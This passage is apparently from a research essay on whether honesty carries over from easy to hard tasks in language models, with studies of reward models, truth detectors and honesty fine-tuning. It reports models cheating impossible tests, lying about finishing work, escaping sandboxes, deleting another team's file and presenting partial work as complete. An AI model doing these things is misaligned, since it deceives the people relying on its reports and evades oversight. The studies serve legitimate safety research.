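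This suggests that a way of working can generalize more widely than answers do, which matters for a disposition such as honesty. However, the method requires a teacher that already works in the desired way, and it can pass on the teacher's bad habits as easily as its good ones, including in areas where nobody is looking for them.

### Judges trained on easy problems

Judgment might carry over to hard problems even if skill does not carry over far enough. People can often recognise a good proof that they could not have found, and a judge that learned on easy problems could perhaps grade answers to hard ones. The developer could then keep hard prompts in training without human grades.

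Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on MATH, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained reward models on the easy levels to score individual solution steps as well as final answers. When these scores helped choose the final answer from 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward model supplying the rewards, reached 34.0%.

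That 34.0% was higher than both the 31.4% from a similar model fine-tuned on all five levels and the 33.0% from an earlier reinforcement learning result that also used all five. But the test covers every level, and the separate scores for easy and hard problems look less impressive. The table compares several of the 7-billion-parameter models. DPO is a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

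| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on levels 1–5 | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Fine-tuning on levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, then DPO on levels 1–3 | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| The same, then DPO on all levels | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |
| The same, then PPO on all levels | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

Most of the improvement came from easy problems. On levels 4 and 5, the best models' scores rose from 14.9% to 16.0%. The scores imply that the test has about 260 problems at those levels, so the gain is roughly three more correct answers.

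The two DPO rows compare training only on easy questions with training on hard ones as well, where the easy-trained judge supplied all the rewards for the hard questions. Adding the hard questions lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. PPO with hard questions did not lower accuracy, but it only matched the model that had never trained on them.

The judge was more useful for choosing between finished answers. Sun and colleagues found that its advantage over a simple majority vote was larger on hard problems than on easy ones. In programming, they similarly found that using a judge trained on introductory problems to choose the best of 16 programs raised the share of interview-level problems that a 34-billion-parameter model fully solved from 6.0% to 10.7%.

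A judge might work better for choosing among answers a model has already written than for training the model, because choosing only requires the judge to be right on average. During reinforcement learning, the model keeps changing in whatever direction earns more reward, so it can find the kinds of answer that the judge overrates. Clymer and colleagues made this point about their own results in 2023, writing that a judge good enough for training would have to generalize well in the worst case.

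### What a judge has learned to prefer

Clymer and colleagues trained judges on one dataset and tested them on another, using 69 pairs of datasets. In some pairs, the two datasets differed in difficulty. After training on easy visual pattern puzzles, a judge built on LLaMA-30B picked the right answer to much harder ones 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The team then selected 15 pairs on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly. They tried seven ways of adapting the judge, including several that read its answer from the model's internal activity. The best method was close to chance or worse on six of the 15. This is not an estimate of how often judges fail in general, because the team chose the pairs for their difficulty, but it shows that none of the seven methods could be trusted to make a judge learn the intended rule.

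The judges' mistakes reflected a preference for internet-like text, including answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Across the test examples, the judges picked the correct answer 66% of the time on average, but they picked the answer to which the untrained model assigned a higher probability 70% of the time. Larger models did better on most of the ordinary pairs, but not on those designed to expose a wrong rule, and their mistakes favored internet-like text more consistently.

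For the kidney review, a preference for typical text would probably favour the bluff, since published reviews seldom describe failed attempts. The judges in these tests date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. But most could score well on the test material if they trained on some of it, so their problem was a failure to carry over the right rule from their original training material rather than a lack of ability.

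A judge can also fail because the material is unfamiliar. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) examines strong models trained on labels from a weaker model, much as a more capable AI might one day be trained on labels from people. The weak model had learned to classify ordinary photographs and then had to label distorted ones. The strong model became more accurate than the weak one when the photographs were undistorted, but ended up less accurate on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion.

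The proposed fix combines several weak models. It starts with the examples on which they all agree and gradually gives more weight to the models that seem reliable. This clearly improved results on images, medical questions and human preferences, but like filtering by agreement, it can fail if the models share a bias.

### Looking for truth inside the model

A researcher can try to read from a model whether it treats a statement as true, instead of training a judge to grade answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several such truth detectors on Llama 3.1 models. One type learned from easy, labelled comparisons between numbers, in the hope that it would work on harder statements. Of the detectors that used no labels, one looked for a pattern in the model's activity that gives a statement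 and its contradiction confident, opposite scores, and another repeatedly fed the model's own true-or-false verdicts back to it as examples.

Earlier tests mostly used data with equal numbers of true and false statements, a definite answer to every question, and no difference between statements more noticeable than whether they were true. Canavan and colleagues removed these simplifications one at a time.

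Canavan and colleagues first tested how a distraction affected detectors that had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a grade-school mathematics problem. The prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, picked at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of verb tense usually by less than two. The researchers think that agreement did more harm because the model represents it more prominently.

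The effect was stronger with real political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. One group of methods, which combined many detectors, avoided this mistake but made a similar one with comments from a news site.

Unbalanced data hurt some of the methods that don't use labels. When every solution in the training set was correct, the detectors that read internal activity became clearly worse at separating correct solutions from incorrect ones. When every solution was incorrect, they did as well as before or better, which surprised the researchers. The detector trained on number comparisons was unaffected because it never used those solutions. A developer with ungraded answers to hard prompts could not tell which of these situations applied.

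The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no factual answer. A good detector would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims scores in the middle. The researchers measured how much of the spread in the scores came from mathematics. A figure near 50% means about equal confidence on both kinds of statement. No method that worked without labels for these questions reached 60%, although some were good at recognising correct mathematics. The team's own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, explains that the method that reused the model's verdicts classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

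Combining detectors, or combining easy labels with unlabelled hard examples, sometimes helped, but no method did well on all the tests. Canavan and colleagues did not test detectors that fine-tune the whole model, and they had the model judge each statement without reasoning first. They also acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is artificial.

Their most important warning is that a detector can fail without anyone noticing. The researchers knew which solutions were correct, so they could see when a detector was following a character's opinion. A developer would want such a detector mainly for questions to which nobody knows the answer. On those questions, confident scores from a detector that tracks opinion or political leaning look just like scores from one that tracks truth. The detector could still do well on standard tests, so the developer might learn of the problem only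 after relying on its scores had done serious harm.

### From accuracy to honesty

Apart from those political claims, the hard questions in these experiments have answers that the experimenters could score against. The experiments therefore show how learning carries over to problems that are harder to do, not to problems that are harder to check. Hase and colleagues say their findings may not apply where almost no amount of human effort can produce reliable labels, as with unsolved scientific questions.

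Accuracy is also a poor measure of how a model behaves when it fails. A model that admits it is stuck gets the same score as one that gives a confident wrong answer, so none of these studies of mathematical skill would distinguish the two.

Honesty might carry over better than skill. Harder mathematics often needs methods that a model never learns from easy problems, but the rule of reporting what failed stays the same. If skill transfers poorly, that is therefore not strong evidence that honesty will too.

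The results on judges and truth detectors are more worrying because they show models learning a rule that fits the training data but differs from the intended rule elsewhere. A detector that follows a character's opinion resembles the human simulator in the diamond vault example, which reports what a person would believe. But the researchers built these detectors on top of a model, and the model's own statements may not follow the same rule.

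Judgment matters for honesty in another way as well. If a model reports only failures that it notices,

$$P(\text{reports} \mid \text{fails}) = P(\text{notices} \mid \text{fails}) \times P(\text{reports} \mid \text{notices})$$

Experiments on judgment mainly test whether a model notices its failures, rather than whether it reports them honestly. Suppose a perfectly honest model notices 90% of its failures on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. It then leaves 10% unreported on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones. A dishonest model could produce the same figures by noticing every failure and concealing some of them. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs hard tasks that the model certainly failed and some evidence of whether it knew it had failed.

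## How honest current models are on hard tasks

To find failures that a model might hide, researchers can enlarge a puzzle until the model gets it wrong, or set a task that has no solution. They can also rely on people who use models heavily on difficult work and later discover what went wrong. Researchers have found high rates of apparently dishonest behaviour with each method, but it is often unclear whether the model knew it had failed.

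### A puzzle of adjustable size

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on a puzzle about who can contact whom. The prompt lists facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" in random order. Contact passes along a chain, so if Brenda can contact Brandon, Lucy can too. The model has to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the person at the start of the chain can contact the person at the end. The answer is yes if the chain is complete and no if one link is missing. The puzzles had between 3 and 80 people, and the researchers asked 1,000 questions of each kind at each size.

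They calculated two scores. The "deceptive intention" score measures whether a model leans toward one kind of mistake:

$$\rho = \log\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{complete chain})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{broken chain})}$$

A model that is equally accurate on both kinds of chain scores zero. A positive score means it tends to invent links, and a negative score means it tends to overlook them. For the "deceptive behaviour" score, the researchers followed each broken-chain question with an easier one about a stretch half as long that contained the same missing link:

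$$\delta = P(\text{wrong on the long question and right on the short one})$$

They treat the short answer as the model's belief and the long answer as what it chose to say. They also ask every question in a reversed form ("cannot contact") and combine the results, so that a preference for the word "Yes" would cancel out.

Both scores rose with puzzle size for most models. Contradictions appeared in puzzles with about 5 people for weaker models and about 20 for stronger ones. Some weak models resorted to guessing on the largest puzzles, which lowered their scores. OpenAI's o4-mini stayed close to zero on both scores up to 80 people. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-4.1 had a higher intention score than GPT-4o.

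Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score alone proves deception. A high intention score could come from a sincere but systematic error, and a high behaviour score could come from guessing. A model that guesses at random has a behaviour score of 0.25, because it gets the long question wrong half the time and the short one right half the time. With 10 people, GPT-4o scored 0.28, close to the score for guessing, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.62, which guessing cannot explain. The researchers argue that when both scores are high, neither sincere error nor guessing accounts for the results, and deception is the likely explanation.

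But overload can also raise both scores. A model might lose track of a 40-person chain and answer yes whenever most of the links seem to be there. If it is right on 95% of complete chains and 30% of broken ones, its intention score is about 1.15. It can still follow a 20-person chain, so after a wrong answer it gets 90% of the short questions right, for a behaviour score of $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$. Both scores are high and grow with the size of the puzzle, although the model never states anything it disbelieves. A correlation between the scores doesn't rule out overload either, because when a model leans toward yes, each extra mistake on a broken chain tends to raise both.

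The models' written reasoning fits this explanation fairly well. In one 80-person puzzle, Qwen3-235B included an invented link in a list of real ones and concluded that the chain was complete. Its reasoning showed no sign of intent to deceive. On broken chains of 40 people, its reasoning before a contradictory answer averaged less than a quarter of its usual length, which suggests that it stopped checking too soon. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, came closer to dishonesty. In one case, it wrote that it had checked "all possible paths" when its reasoning had not mentioned all the names.

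The puzzle also demands a one-word answer, so a model cannot be fully honest about its doubts. Wu and colleagues suspect that models may deceive more on difficult tasks because the deception is harder to verify there, but they admit they have no definitive evidence. This experiment could not provide it, because a short program can instantly check any of the puzzles, including the large ones that models find hard. The experiment does show that models contradict themselves more as a task gets harder to do.

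### Tasks with no solution

Every model fails an impossible task, so a model's share of dishonest answers equals the share of failures it hides. A difference between two models therefore can't come from one of them failing more often.

Bowkis and colleagues cite two results from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. The GPT-5.5 figure is a better measure of honesty, because a model that cheats on a test isn't lying if it says so openly.

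A blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, reproduces Anthropic's results for five models, with and without an instruction not to cheat:

| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

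Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be if each model had made 40 attempts. In that case, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts and could easily be chance. The drop from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is too large for that, so the model could often refrain from cheating but needed to be asked.

Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always help. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, also covers impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. When the models were told not to cheat on these tasks, Mythos Preview's cheating rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

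The newest Claude models do much better on a related test. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Most could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%. The rate fell sharply within a few months, though Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested. Because the test counts forbidden actions, it would not detect a model that stayed inside the sandbox, failed, and described its failure misleadingly.

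Every model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attempted to cheat at least some of the time. In one case, staff had misconfigured a hacking exercise, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, and AISI concludes that the details of each model's training matter a great deal.

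### Tasks with a tempting shortcut

Most real tasks are possible, and a model can choose to do them or fake them. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI agents to build models that predict values in a table. Two of the tasks had both a real pattern to learn and a shortcut. In one, the same people or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up much of the answer instead of predicting it. The shortcut improved the public score but failed on new data the agent never saw.

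Agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of runs on that task and 72.5% on the other. In a third task the labels were coin flips, so there was nothing to learn and an honest agent would say so. Only 16.3% of those runs ended in an inflated result, so impossibility alone doesn't make models cheat at a high rate. An easy shortcut mattered more in this benchmark. The 16.3% is the least certain figure because the two AI judges disagreed most on the third task. It also doesn't measure how many of the other runs plainly reported finding nothing.

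Over all three tasks, the rate was 57.1%. This may overstate dishonesty, because in half the runs the researchers asked only for the best public score, and an agent could reasonably think that anything that raised the score was welcome. But warning agents against shortcuts lowered the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

A larger comparison, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, appeared in December 2026 and measures how often agents from 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the figures at the high end, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

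The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of cheating that the test covers: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

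A tester can check all of this by looking at whether the file is still there and whether the report exists. The difficulty of detecting cheating probably limits what such a benchmark can include. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. It instead plants opportunities to cheat, so that a program can automatically detect when a model takes one.

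GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate is therefore good evidence about conduct that leaves a trace, but it doesn't show whether the model is honest everywhere or only where a check is likely. Omitting a failed step from a kidney review, for example, leaves no such trace. Even on tasks like Gray Swan's, an agent with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 opportunities has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

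### A heavy user's account of overselling

The best-known description of what happens on less checkable work is still Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research. Besides the omissions already described, Greenblatt reports cases in which the model presented partial work as something better:

- Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several jobs at once, and to make the jobs interruptible. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, added no interruptions and tested nothing. Its summary described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. The existing tests passed, because the code they tested had not changed.
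- On security tasks, models sometimes simulated parts of an attack and then presented the mostly simulated result as a full success.
- Several agents worked on the same problem in parallel, and one of them got a much better score by blatant cheating. The model that had to compare and merge their work did not clearly flag this, so Greenblatt spent time improving a mixture that included the cheat.

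On some very hard tasks that no program could grade cleanly, Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. Using other AIs as reviewers helped only partly, because the write-ups sometimes persuaded them too. Runs in which the model cheated and exaggerated could look better to a reviewer while achieving less.

The post draws on other people's impressions and on Greenblatt's own work with two models, which often ran unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability. Greenblatt warns that these conditions make the problems more common and more visible than in typical use. They also produce more failures, and so more opportunities to hide one. The post has no control group and reports few rates, but it is useful because Greenblatt worked with the results long enough to discover what was wrong with them, which a quick grader would not have done.

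One reader replied that agents in a project called AI Village had behaved similarly, for example by marking hacking challenges as completed instead of solving them. Anthropic's figures on everyday use are more reassuring. Its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. But a long task can involve many completions, and the figure covers attempts to evade safety filters or reach forbidden services, not misleading summaries.

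Greenblatt also predicted how models would behave a year later on tasks equally close to the limits of their ability. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. For tasks like the kidney review, on which experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work, Greenblatt thought it very likely that similar problems would persist.

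These predictions are for April 2027. The fall in sandbox escapes and the low scores at the top of Gray Swan's ranking fit the expectation that developers would fix the easily measured problems first, but they are little evidence of whether the other problems will persist.

### Whether the model knew

A sceptic could reply that most of this is incompetence, which will decrease as models become more capable. A model that does not realise it has skipped half a task is not hiding anything. Greenblatt accepts that for many of the examples it is unclear how much is due to misalignment and how much to lack of ability.

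The strongest evidence against the reply is that models often identified the problem as soon as someone asked. When Greenblatt asked whether the program really used the new method, Opus 4.5 said it did not. When asked, the model that merged the parallel attempts immediately said that one of them had cheated. Another model built a set of test questions that gave away part of their answers. It displayed a neat sample without comment, but found the flaw immediately when Greenblatt asked if it noticed any issues.

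As with the skipped work described earlier, these admissions don't show that the model had found the problem before someone asked. A model may also answer no to a question such as "did you complete the full instructions?" because the wording suggests that answer. Greenblatt mentions one case in which a model was asked to look for issues in some work and kept asking where the issue was when there wasn't one.

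As a control, an experimenter could ask the same question after both complete and incomplete tasks. If the model says that 90% of the incomplete tasks are incomplete, and wrongly says the same of only 5% of the complete ones, it can tell them apart. If it says so for 90% of both, its admissions don't indicate whether a task is incomplete. To find out whether the model knew *before* it was asked, the experimenter needs a record from that time, such as its reasoning or an error message it had read. The failed setup script described earlier is one of the better cases because the model had already received output containing the errors.

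Prasad and colleagues had a language model examine the runs that both judges had classed as cheating. For six of the seven agents, it found signs of awareness in at least 88% of these runs, meaning that the agent had named the shortcut or questioned the method while working. Incompetence doesn't explain those runs well, but an agent can know what it is doing and still think it is allowed. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its cheating runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a similar finding by Kunvar Thaman, who saw an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes and suggests that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

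In AISI's tests, models also did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI concedes that some models may have misunderstood the rules. The models' reasoning often contained nothing about the cheating, so finding no mention of cheating there is weak evidence that a model didn't cheat. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

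Overload could explain most of the contradictions in the contact puzzle, but it doesn't explain well why agents name a shortcut and then use it. Overselling on large tasks is probably an intermediate case, in which the model could have checked its work but had no strong tendency to do so, or to mention what a check would reveal. Greater skill alone may not fix overselling, because although a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, people also give it harder tasks, and it can write a more convincing account of a failure.

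### Bad grades or missing prompts

Greenblatt mainly blames the overselling on training that included hard-to-check tasks and graded them badly, so even if the overselling is dishonest, leaving prompts out didn't necessarily cause it.

Some details in the post support this explanation. The models tended to skip parts of a task that they were likely to fail and that a program couldn't easily check. They then listed everything else they had done, sometimes with check marks. Greenblatt thinks training may have rewarded them for avoiding obvious failures and not mentioning that they had done so. An ordinary habit of finishing with a clear answer would be less likely to produce work so well suited to satisfying a hurried reviewer.

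A comparison between companies suggests the same. Some people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less than Anthropic's models did but was also less competent at vague or hard-to-check tasks. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic trained its models more on hard-to-grade tasks, which made them both more useful for such work and more likely to exaggerate. These reports are second-hand, and the companies' training differs in many other ways.

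Other parts of the post fit missing prompts better. On conceptual and writing tasks, the models seemed to Greenblatt to barely try, and Greenblatt expects this to have partly separate causes. A model might behave that way if training had never rewarded effort on similar work. In a footnote, Greenblatt also allows that some of the overselling may come from habits that carried over badly from other tasks, without reasonable training on hard-to-check tasks to correct them. That is close to the argument about exclusion. The two causes can operate together, since a developer may grade some hard prompts badly and leave others out. They predict different things:

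| | Bad grading | Missing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Where overselling is worst | Hard tasks like those in training | Hard tasks unlike any in training |
| What it looks like | Work designed to satisfy a reviewer | Habits from easier tasks, or little effort |
| Effect of removing badly graded prompts | Less overselling | Little change |
| Effect of adding hard prompts with trustworthy grades for honesty | Less overselling | Less overselling |

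Developers could easily misread the last row. If a company adds well-graded hard prompts and overselling falls, it knows that adding them helped, but not what caused the overselling.

Outsiders can't apply the other rows to commercial models, because they don't know which prompts were in training. An experiment could settle the matter for a particular model. It would use data-analysis tasks with a hidden flaw that makes one step fail, so that the experimenters know about the failure but a reader of the final report probably wouldn't. They would then train three copies of the same model:

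1. Copy A trains only on easy tasks with reliable grades.
2. Copy B trains on the same easy tasks and also on hard ones, which a judge grades after reading only the final report.
3. Copy C trains on the same tasks as B, but the grader of the hard ones knows about the flaw and rewards the model for reporting it.

Finally, the experimenters would give all three copies new hard tasks that they are certain to fail, and count how many failures each one notices but leaves out of its report. With invented numbers, the results might be:

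| Main cause | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad grading | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Missing prompts | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Both | 25% | 40% | 10% |

Comparing A with B shows the harm that bad grades do, and comparing A with C shows what the model loses when the hard prompts are left out. Also testing the model before this training would show whether copy A learned to hide failures or did so from the start.

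Parts of this experiment have already been done. Wen and colleagues ran something similar to testing copy B before and after training, and found that bad grading can produce persuasive errors. Anthropic's experience with its Claude 4 models shows that leaving prompts out of training can also cause misbehaviour. Neither measures how much each cause contributes to overselling.

The experimenters would have to make sure that the easy tasks had reliable grades. Gray Swan, quoted by TechRadar, says that models often learn to cheat when training rewards them for passing a check without doing the task. This can happen even on tasks that look easy to grade, such as programs with poorly written tests. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that a model trained on fairly harmless cheats later used cheats that required serious harm and evading oversight. If a few tests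 in the easy set were flawed, copy A could learn to hide failures there and then do the same on hard tasks. The experimenters would then wrongly attribute this to the missing prompts, when the flawed tests had caused it.

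## Whether honesty training carries over to situations it did not include

Several teams have run simpler experiments in which they trained a model to be honest in one situation and tested it in another. Their results differ, partly because they changed different things between training and testing. A kidney review differs from a typical training prompt in being hard to check, but it can also differ in three other ways:

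- New topic: the subject or the form of the task is different, such as a long review instead of a quiz question.
- New pressure: the model has a different or stronger reason to be dishonest, such as an instruction to hide something.
- Greater difficulty: the model is more likely to fail, or less able to tell whether it has failed.

Honesty might carry over across one of these distances and not another.

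### Training a model to admit wrong answers

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested a method called self-report fine-tuning on OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

1. They generated 385 high-school-level questions in 12 subjects, each with a right and a wrong answer.
2. They turned each question into two short dialogues. In one, the assistant answers correctly. In the other it answers wrongly, for example by giving "apoptosis" as the term for cell death caused by injury.
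3. The user then asks whether that answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly.
4. They fine-tuned the model on all 770 dialogues, including the first answers. The model therefore learned to give false answers half the time and to admit them when asked.

In the tests, the model carried out long tasks instead of answering quiz questions. Its system prompt (the developer's instructions, given before the conversation) gave it a second objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, it booked flights for conference visitors and had to favour American Airlines, although those flights cost far more. In another, it had to share a user's location with an outsider. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it was pursuing a secret objective.

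Honesty carried over to a new topic and a new pressure. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective when it had one. After the training, it almost always admitted it, and it claimed a secret objective in no more than 1% of cases where it had none. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

Part of this effect may be disobedience rather than honesty. On a separate test, the training reduced how often the model followed its system prompt when a user asked for the opposite, from 72% to 61%. The system prompt also told the model to keep its secret, so the model may have made some admissions because it was less obedient. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, but they could not rule it out.

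The model could also easily identify what it was hiding, because the objective was in its prompt. Like the overselling models Greenblatt described, it made its admissions in reply to direct questions, which a doctor reading four confidently written pages about kidney screening may not think to ask.

### Why there has to be a lie to correct

Li and colleagues then trained another copy only on the second replies, so that it learned to admit false answers but not to give them. Most of the benefit disappeared. The copy revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any of the four tasks, and on two of them it became much less likely to admit having a hidden objective. Adding an instruction to answer falsely during training restored part of the benefit.

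Their explanation is that GPT-4.1 was already honest about these simple mistakes, so there was little to correct. Training it only to give false answers lowered the accuracy of its replies about these mistakes from 99% to 72%. Once the model had learned some dishonesty, training it to admit mistakes made a larger change, and that change generalized further.

Wang and colleagues met the same condition in a more natural way. They wrote system prompts that led Claude to deceive users, such as instructions to a car-repair assistant to play down dangerous faults. Half of their training examples had the model confess to such instructions, and the other half had it confess to a lie it had already told. They then measured honesty in five settings:

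| Setting | What the model is dishonest about | Why |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Facts | A role gives it a reason to lie |
| Harm Pressure | Answers to multiple-choice questions | The user seems to want to cause harm |
| Password Lock | Its ability to solve mathematics problems | Training taught it to do badly without a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | An encrypted instruction that it follows | Training taught it to deny knowing the instruction |
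| Auditing game | Its habit of exploiting flaws in reward models | Training taught it to hide the habit |

The average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the researchers also used prompts that encourage honesty. Fine-tuning on code, ordinary instructions or web text had a clearly smaller effect. This comparison matters because three of the models had been trained to lie, and any further training might have reduced the lying.

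The 52% is an average over very different cases. Half of the training data resembled MASK, so that setting was not entirely new. The researchers chose the Harm Pressure questions so that the original model would score 0%, which lowers the starting average. Password Lock is a doubtful case of lying, because the model may have believed some of its wrong answers. Progress was smallest in the auditing game, where fine-tuning reached 36%.

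OpenAI took a third approach, training models to write a separate confession after each answer. The results are harder to interpret because the model already confessed fairly honestly before this training.

This condition matters a great deal for a developer who keeps only easy prompts. Suppose a model hides 1% of its failures on easy prompts and 40% on hard ones. The developer gives it prompts on which it is certain to fail, samples eight answers to each, and rewards those that admit the failure. A group teaches the model something only if it contains both admissions and concealments. That happens with probability

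$$1 - h^8 - (1-h)^8$$

where $h$ is the share of failures the model hides. On the easy prompts about 8% of groups contain both, and on the hard ones about 98% do. If the model never hides a failure on easy prompts, no group does, and honesty training there corrects nothing.

Leaving out hard prompts could therefore exclude from training most of the dishonesty it might have corrected. Easy prompts may still be useful. Wang and colleagues used prompts where deception was easy to recognise, and added pressure to make it tempting. But they corrected models that lied when instructed to, and none of their five settings tests whether this also corrects a model's habit of leaving out a failed step.

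### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected lies that open-weight models told in 12 settings, including flattery, role-play, pretended inability and false accounts of the model's own reasoning. They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about half of these kinds of lie and tested them on the other half.

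The models were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful answer, where guessing gives 0.5. On the kinds of lie used in training, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds of lie it stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. More varied training data did not help.

How well the training carried over depended on how similar the lies looked on the surface. A detector trained on one kind of pretended inability worked well on another, in which the model deliberately chose bad chess moves, but detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised pretended inability. The models had apparently learned what particular lies look like instead of how to report whether they had said something they believed to be false.

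Self-report fine-tuning succeeded on a different task, in which the hidden objective is written in the prompt. A model that flatters a user or misdescribes its reasoning may have no access to why it answered as it did, which Hopkins and colleagues suggest as one explanation for the failure here. Another is that some of the labels were wrong, since a GPT-5 judge changed about a quarter of them. Larger models did much better without the training, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when asked in a simple prompt. The failure may therefore reflect this kind of training more than a limit on what a capable model can report.

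### Supplied mistakes and the model's own

Self-report fine-tuning has the drawback of teaching a model to give false answers. In spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by training GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes that it really makes. They asked it each question in a large multiple-choice test ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly in 40% to 80% of attempts. They then trained one version to admit its own wrong answers and another, on the same questions, to admit supplied wrong answers that it had never chosen.

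| Test | Original GPT-4.1 | Own mistakes | Supplied mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits wrong answers more often than right ones, when told to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake | About 5 points | 5 points | 48 points |
| Gets factual questions wrong that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly | 9% | 11% | 48% |

On the tests with hidden objectives, the version trained on supplied mistakes was again close to perfect at admitting them, and the version trained on the model's own mistakes did much worse. But the second version still admitted errors under a milder instruction to defend its answer, while the original model did not.

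The method that spread honesty widely also made the model wrong on nearly half of the questions it knew the answers to. The original recipe had a similar effect, with 43% errors. No developer could release such a model as an assistant. The original model's error rate was essentially zero according to the summary of the work, but 9% according to the detailed results.

A developer could use the fine-tuned model only to answer questions about another model's work. Li and colleagues tested this on tasks that the unmodified GPT-4.1 had carried out. Their fine-tuned model still detected hidden objectives well, only slightly worse than before, but a false cover story now misled it on every task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the honest persona in a small set of added parameters that are switched off while the main model works, so honesty training can neither damage the main model's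 answers nor make them more honest.

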